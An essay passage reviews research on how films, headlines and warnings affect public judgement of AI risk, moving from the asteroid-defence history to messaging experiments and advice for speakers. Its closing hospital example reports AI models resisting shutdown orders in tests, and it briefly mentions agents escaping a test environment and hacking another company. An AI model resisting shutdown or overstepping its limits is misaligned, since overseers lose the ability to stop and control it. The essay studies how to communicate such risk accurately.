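NASA Ames dates the first request to 1991 and credits it to the leadership of George Brown, a Democratic congressman. Accounts of most of the later steps come from people who took part, including the astronomer David Morrison in *NEO News* (2000). NASA made its commitment six weeks before *Armageddon* opened, so that film can't have helped to bring it about. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for 13 days by then, but The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported on the day of the hearing that NASA already had the 90% goal and was spending $3 million that year on the search.

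The films could still have helped to keep the programme going. Aviation Week's *Technology, Films Drove Awareness Of NEO Threat*, a profile of the scientist who ran it, credits them in its headline with making people aware of the danger. But when Morrison recalled the events around NASA's change of mind, he mentioned the false alarm and several television documentaries, not the two films. The comet may also have contributed to both the films and the funding, in which case they would have arrived together even if neither affected the other.

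*Meteor*, an asteroid film with Sean Connery, came out in 1979, so Ord was wrong to think the 1998 films were the first. It earned only about half its budget at the American box office, and more than a decade passed before Congress asked NASA for a study. Fiction's clearest contribution came before the 1998 films and was only a name. Astronomers called their search the Spaceguard Survey after a project in a 1970s novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

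Ord was "not that optimistic" about repeating the success with other risks. Everyone agrees that a large asteroid would do terrible damage, and astronomers can calculate the path of any they find. A film about an asteroid only has to draw attention to a danger whose mechanism people already accept, but people still argue about how AI would cause a disaster. AI has also had a famous film, The Terminator, since 1984, yet in 2022 skluug was still complaining that hardly anyone was trying to prevent the disaster it depicts.

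The asteroid hearing included a good example of how to use a film. In his *Statement on The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998), the astronomer Clark Chapman brought up *Deep Impact* himself. He told Congress that an object as large as the film's comet hits Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, and was a fit subject for science fiction but "nothing to worry about". He then discussed asteroids about a mile wide, which hit hundreds of times more often and could still kill billions of people. Astronomers had found only about 12% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide that could strike Earth, and he explained what it would cost to look for the rest.

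## How messages and warnings about AI risk change judgement

Chapman could tell Congress roughly how often a comet as large as the one in *Deep Impact* hits the Earth, so his listeners could check whether the film had misled them. Nobody has a figure like that for an AI disaster, so researchers who test messages about AI have mostly measured something easier, such as whether people become more worried or more willing to act. A message can have either effect while making someone's estimate of the risk less accurate.

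### Headlines, talks and pictures

The largest experiments tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening passage. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

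The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely AI was to cause such an outcome "or be capable of causing" it, so someone could give a higher rating because they thought AI was more powerful, without thinking a disaster was more probable.

Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looked like distraction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age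 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that dramatic risks could still divert funding and regulators' attention from present harms.

Ratings rose after people read headlines about AI destroying humanity, but they should have fallen if people overcorrected by automatically discounting anything that sounded like a film. However, the headlines imitated the New York Times, and nobody called them science fiction. Hoes did use such a label when she announced the results, saying that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* called the phrase "totally inappropriate". It would be useful to repeat the experiment with "sci-fi doom" above the extinction headlines for half of the readers.

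People can accept a warning and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

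This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how convincing they find any of them. A message could come last and still be convincing if the others were more so. The researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI or try to influence policy, and they wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. For that purpose, they recommend stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". This relies on the availability heuristic, which is a sensible way to get attention but a poor way to give people an accurate idea of the risk.

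At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose by 6 points in about an hour. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look much larger, but the mean is a better guide to how far the audience moved. People chose from seven ranges, and the median only moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). Among 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, so one person changing their answer can be enough to move it by 20 points.

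The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* with Greg Kestin, who chaired the discussion and put counterarguments to him. The study had no comparison group, and people who had just heard Soares make his case may have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could honestly give a higher figure than their overall estimate.

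Speakers who don't want their audience to think of HAL often avoid saying that an AI "thinks" or "decides". Avoiding these words seems to make little difference. In the main part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, researchers gave 718 people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the other said "the mechanisms behind them" instead. They compared 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI. The evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other.

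Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought much less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence that they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though this was much closer to what the articles were about. People may become gloomier about AI in general without changing their minds about a particular failure. (The change on safety testing is also less certain than it looks, because people answered different questions on that subject before and after reading.)

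Pictures from films have had little effect by themselves. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in the March 2020 survey that asked Americans what "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Some of the 1,936 respondents saw pictures of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the robot villain of an Avengers film. Others saw virtual assistants, friendly household robots or no picture. Separately, some read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither.

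The pictures made no significant difference overall to people's support for AI, measured on the same scale from 0 to 4 as before. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film robots with the frightening statement, so the pictures may have strengthened the statement's message. But chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of the 16 combinations, and the way pictures and statements combined explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

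Overall, people who saw a picture of Skynet didn't support AI more than those who saw no picture, as we would expect if the picture had made them suspect a bias and overcorrect for it. Some may have become more afraid while others corrected, with the two effects cancelling out. For the hospital manager, a picture of HAL on a staff leaflet probably matters less than what the leaflet says.

### More persuaded or more accurate

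*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment with 862 Germans. It used two versions of a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. People who read the version stressing the benefits trusted AI more than people who read the version stressing uncertainty and possible harm. Both versions described the same chatbot, so the two average levels of trust can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to right.

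The Harvard survey allows a rough check, because it recorded how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, but after the talk people who knew less tended to give higher ones, so newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people.

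If the experts were right, the talk made the newcomers less accurate. But the experts are a poor benchmark, because they were only ten people who had chosen to attend a talk on extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but those researchers weren't told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is an improvement only if their answers also became better.

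*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a research group that advises charities on communication, came closer to measuring accuracy. Researchers asked 250 people nine questions about what AI is and can do, showed each person one of five short definitions, and then asked the questions again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. People's answers improved on average, and the two best definitions made them less inclined to describe AI as sentient or conscious. Only 21% said their understanding had changed. Everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the questions twice.

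This is useful evidence that a sentence about how AI works can weaken one idea from films. But "better" here means closer to the answers that FrameWorks considered correct, and the definitions don't cover agents. Someone who learns that AI finds patterns in data has no reason to expect it to break out of a test environment and hack another company. They may stop imagining a conscious machine like HAL and assume that AI is harmless software instead. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), a guide for communicators, recommends giving a definition early and repeating it often. That seems good advice if the definition also explains how the failure under discussion could happen.

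### When warnings spread to true claims

"Be careful, that sounds like science fiction" is a warning, and researchers have tested warnings much more thoroughly on false news than on AI. In one experiment, a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe both false and true headlines. Labelling particular headlines "Rated false" lowered belief in those headlines without affecting belief in unlabelled true ones.

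Other researchers have found the same side effect with longer messages. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These messages reduced false beliefs but made people more sceptical of accurate information. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that people warned about realistic AI-made fake videos became more likely to distrust real political videos.

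The false headlines had not made the true ones more believable, so any drop in belief in the true ones was an overcorrection. It would likewise be an overcorrection if a warning about HAL made the hospital manager less worried about corrupted patient records.

Wojdynski, Binford and Jefferson (2019), in *Looks Real, or Really Fake?*, showed 49 people four science articles. Those who had read a warning were better at telling the true articles from the false ones. The experiment was very small, but it is a reason not to assume that every warning backfires.

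Whether a warning helps overall depends on how many of the claims people meet are true. Suppose it lowers the share of true claims that people believe by *a* percentage points and the share of false claims they believe by *b*. If *s* is the share of claims that are true, then:

change in correct judgements = (1 − *s*) × *b* − *s* × *a*

If a warning lowered accuracy on true claims by 5 points (*a*) and raised accuracy on false claims by 15 points (*b*), both invented figures, it would raise overall accuracy by 5 points when half the claims are true. It would have no net effect when 75% are true, and would lower accuracy by 3 points when 90% are. Experimenters often show equal numbers of true and false items, but most of the news people normally see is true, so a warning can look better in an experiment than it would be in ordinary life.

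Some kinds of claims about AI must be true much more often than others. A report from a company or an outside investigator that AI agents hacked another organization is probably true, even if it sounds like a film, while a detailed description of how machines will rule the world in 2090 is almost certainly wrong. Telling people that a claim sounds like science fiction might improve their judgement of detailed predictions but worsen their judgement of incident reports.

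This comparison has limits. Readers can check whether a headline is true, but an estimate of AI risk concerns something that may not have happened yet. A warning about false news also suggests that someone is trying to deceive the reader, while filmmakers don't pretend that their robots are real. The experiments make it plausible that a general warning about films would lower people's estimates of AI failures even where films had not raised those estimates, but this still needs testing.

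Asking people to judge a claim may work better than warning them about it. *I Think This News Is Accurate* reports that asking people to endorse a headline's accuracy made them less likely to share fake news and more likely to share real news. A general warning only makes people more doubtful. Sharing is different from believing, but a speaker discussing AI risk could easily try the same approach by asking "Which parts of this do you think are accurate?" instead of saying that the story sounds like a film.

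### The zombie campaign

In 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published humorous advice on surviving a zombie apocalypse. The purpose was serious, since the water, food and medicines that would help against zombies would also help in a hurricane. The campaign spread very quickly online.

Fraustino and Ma compared the zombie message with more serious ones. According to *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters*, people who received the humorous version had weaker intentions to prepare for an emergency and look for more information. *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic* adds that humour can encourage people to act in a mild crisis but makes them less likely to protect themselves in a severe one.

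This is a reason for the manager not to open a safety briefing with a joke about HAL. It is weaker evidence about serious comparisons with films. The zombies were funny and fictional, so we can't tell which of these weakened people's intentions. They also stood in for hurricanes, and nobody worried about zombies themselves, whereas people who mention *The Terminator* often mean that something like it could happen. The researchers measured what people intended to do, and someone might feel less urgency about buying bottled water after the joke but still think a hurricane just as likely.

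Serious fiction may work better. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, and think it succeeded because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If they are right, a film about AI should have more influence once its audience has heard of a real incident that resembles the plot.

### Advice for speakers

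Nobody appears to have tested how any of the following advice affects the accuracy of people's AI risk estimates. The grades in the table show how strongly the nearest available evidence supports each item.

| Advice | Nearest test | What researchers measured | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the mechanism before mentioning a film | Short definitions of AI | Understanding of AI | Weak |
| Name the features to discount and those to keep | Labels on particular headlines compared with a general warning | Belief in true and false news | Moderate, but from another subject |
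| Ask for separate estimates of several failures, and of none | None | Nothing | Reasoning only |
| Give a documented case | Messages about jobs, children and extinction | Which messages people found compelling | Moderate for attention, none for accuracy |
| State the uncertainty | Balanced and one-sided articles about disinformation | Perceived danger | Weak, and from another subject |

Research on when to correct a false claim also gives some indirect support to the advice to explain the mechanism first. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* reports that correcting a false headline after people saw it reduced their belief in it a week later, while correcting it beforehand did not significantly reduce their belief. A speaker who opens with "this isn't like *The Terminator*" is correcting a comparison the listener may not have made. It is probably better to explain how an agent could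 come to ignore an order, and discuss the film if someone brings it up.

Warnings that name particular features of a story have the best support, because a general warning doesn't tell listeners where to stop discounting. For example, the warning "HAL's wish to survive is a poor guide, but agents have carried on after orders to stop" tells them which part to discount and which to keep. The flexible correction model also suggests that people need this guidance.

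Asking for separate estimates would help expose the benign default. Suppose a member of the hospital's staff gives an 8% chance that an agent will ignore a shutdown order within five years, a 20% chance that one will corrupt patient records and a 15% chance of some other serious failure. The chance of no serious failure can't be more than 80%, because corrupted records alone have a 20% chance. It can't be less than 57%, because the three estimates add up to 43% and the failures can overlap. Someone who answers "95%" has contradicted themselves, and the manager can ask which figure they want to change. A long list of failures might push people's estimates up, so it would be worth asking half the staff about "no serious failure" first.

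Anyone describing a documented AI failure needs to give the number of runs in which it could have happened, or at least admit that nobody knows. Otherwise a story about one escaped agent could have the same effect on people's estimates as a film, and they may find it harder to discount because it is true.

The evidence on uncertainty comes from an experiment in which Americans read an article about disinformation. A version that stressed only the dangers made people more worried and more supportive of heavy restrictions. A balanced version, which also covered evidence that the effects are limited, made them less worried. Research suggested that people had been too worried about disinformation to begin with. A speaker on AI can't assume the same of their audience, and should explain both the unknowns that could make the risk higher and those that could make it lower.

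### One message, three versions

Suppose the manager has to tell staff about the hospital's new agents, and wants to use the shutdown tests. She could write an alarming message:

> AI models have started refusing to shut down. In tests, the best of them stayed on up to 95% of the time. We have all seen how that film ends, and these machines arrive on our wards next week.

She could also use the same research to reassure them:

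> Forget the killer robots. Our new agents are tools, and they do what staff tell them. In tests, a simple instruction made a leading model shut down every time.

Both messages quote a real result. The first leaves out the instruction that made most of the difference, and the second leaves out the model that mostly ignored it. A calibrated version has to include both:

> Our new agents learned to finish tasks, so one may occasionally keep working after you tell it to stop. In a test with maths problems, three leading models did this at least 88% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown almost stopped this in two of them, but the third still carried on 72% of the time. We don't know how often this would happen on a ward. An agent can ignore an instruction to stop without hating anyone the way a film robot does. After you tell it to stop, check that it has. If it hasn't, call the IT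 desk and they will cut off its access.

The last two sentences matter because fear can also lead people to dismiss a danger. According to *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters*, people who receive a frightening message may act to reduce the danger, especially if they know what to do, or they may control their fear by denying or minimizing the risk. Staff who read the alarming version have nothing to do except worry, and some might decide that the risk is silly.

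The calibrated version is about three times as long as the others, and staff may not finish it. To find out whether it is worth the extra length, the manager could give each version to a different group and ask everyone to predict how many of 100 shutdown orders a new model will ignore. She could then run the test and see which group came closest. This would measure accuracy directly, at least for one failure mode. She would need to repeat the test with several models, because if a single model happened to stop every time, the staff who had read the reassuring version would look like the best forecasters.
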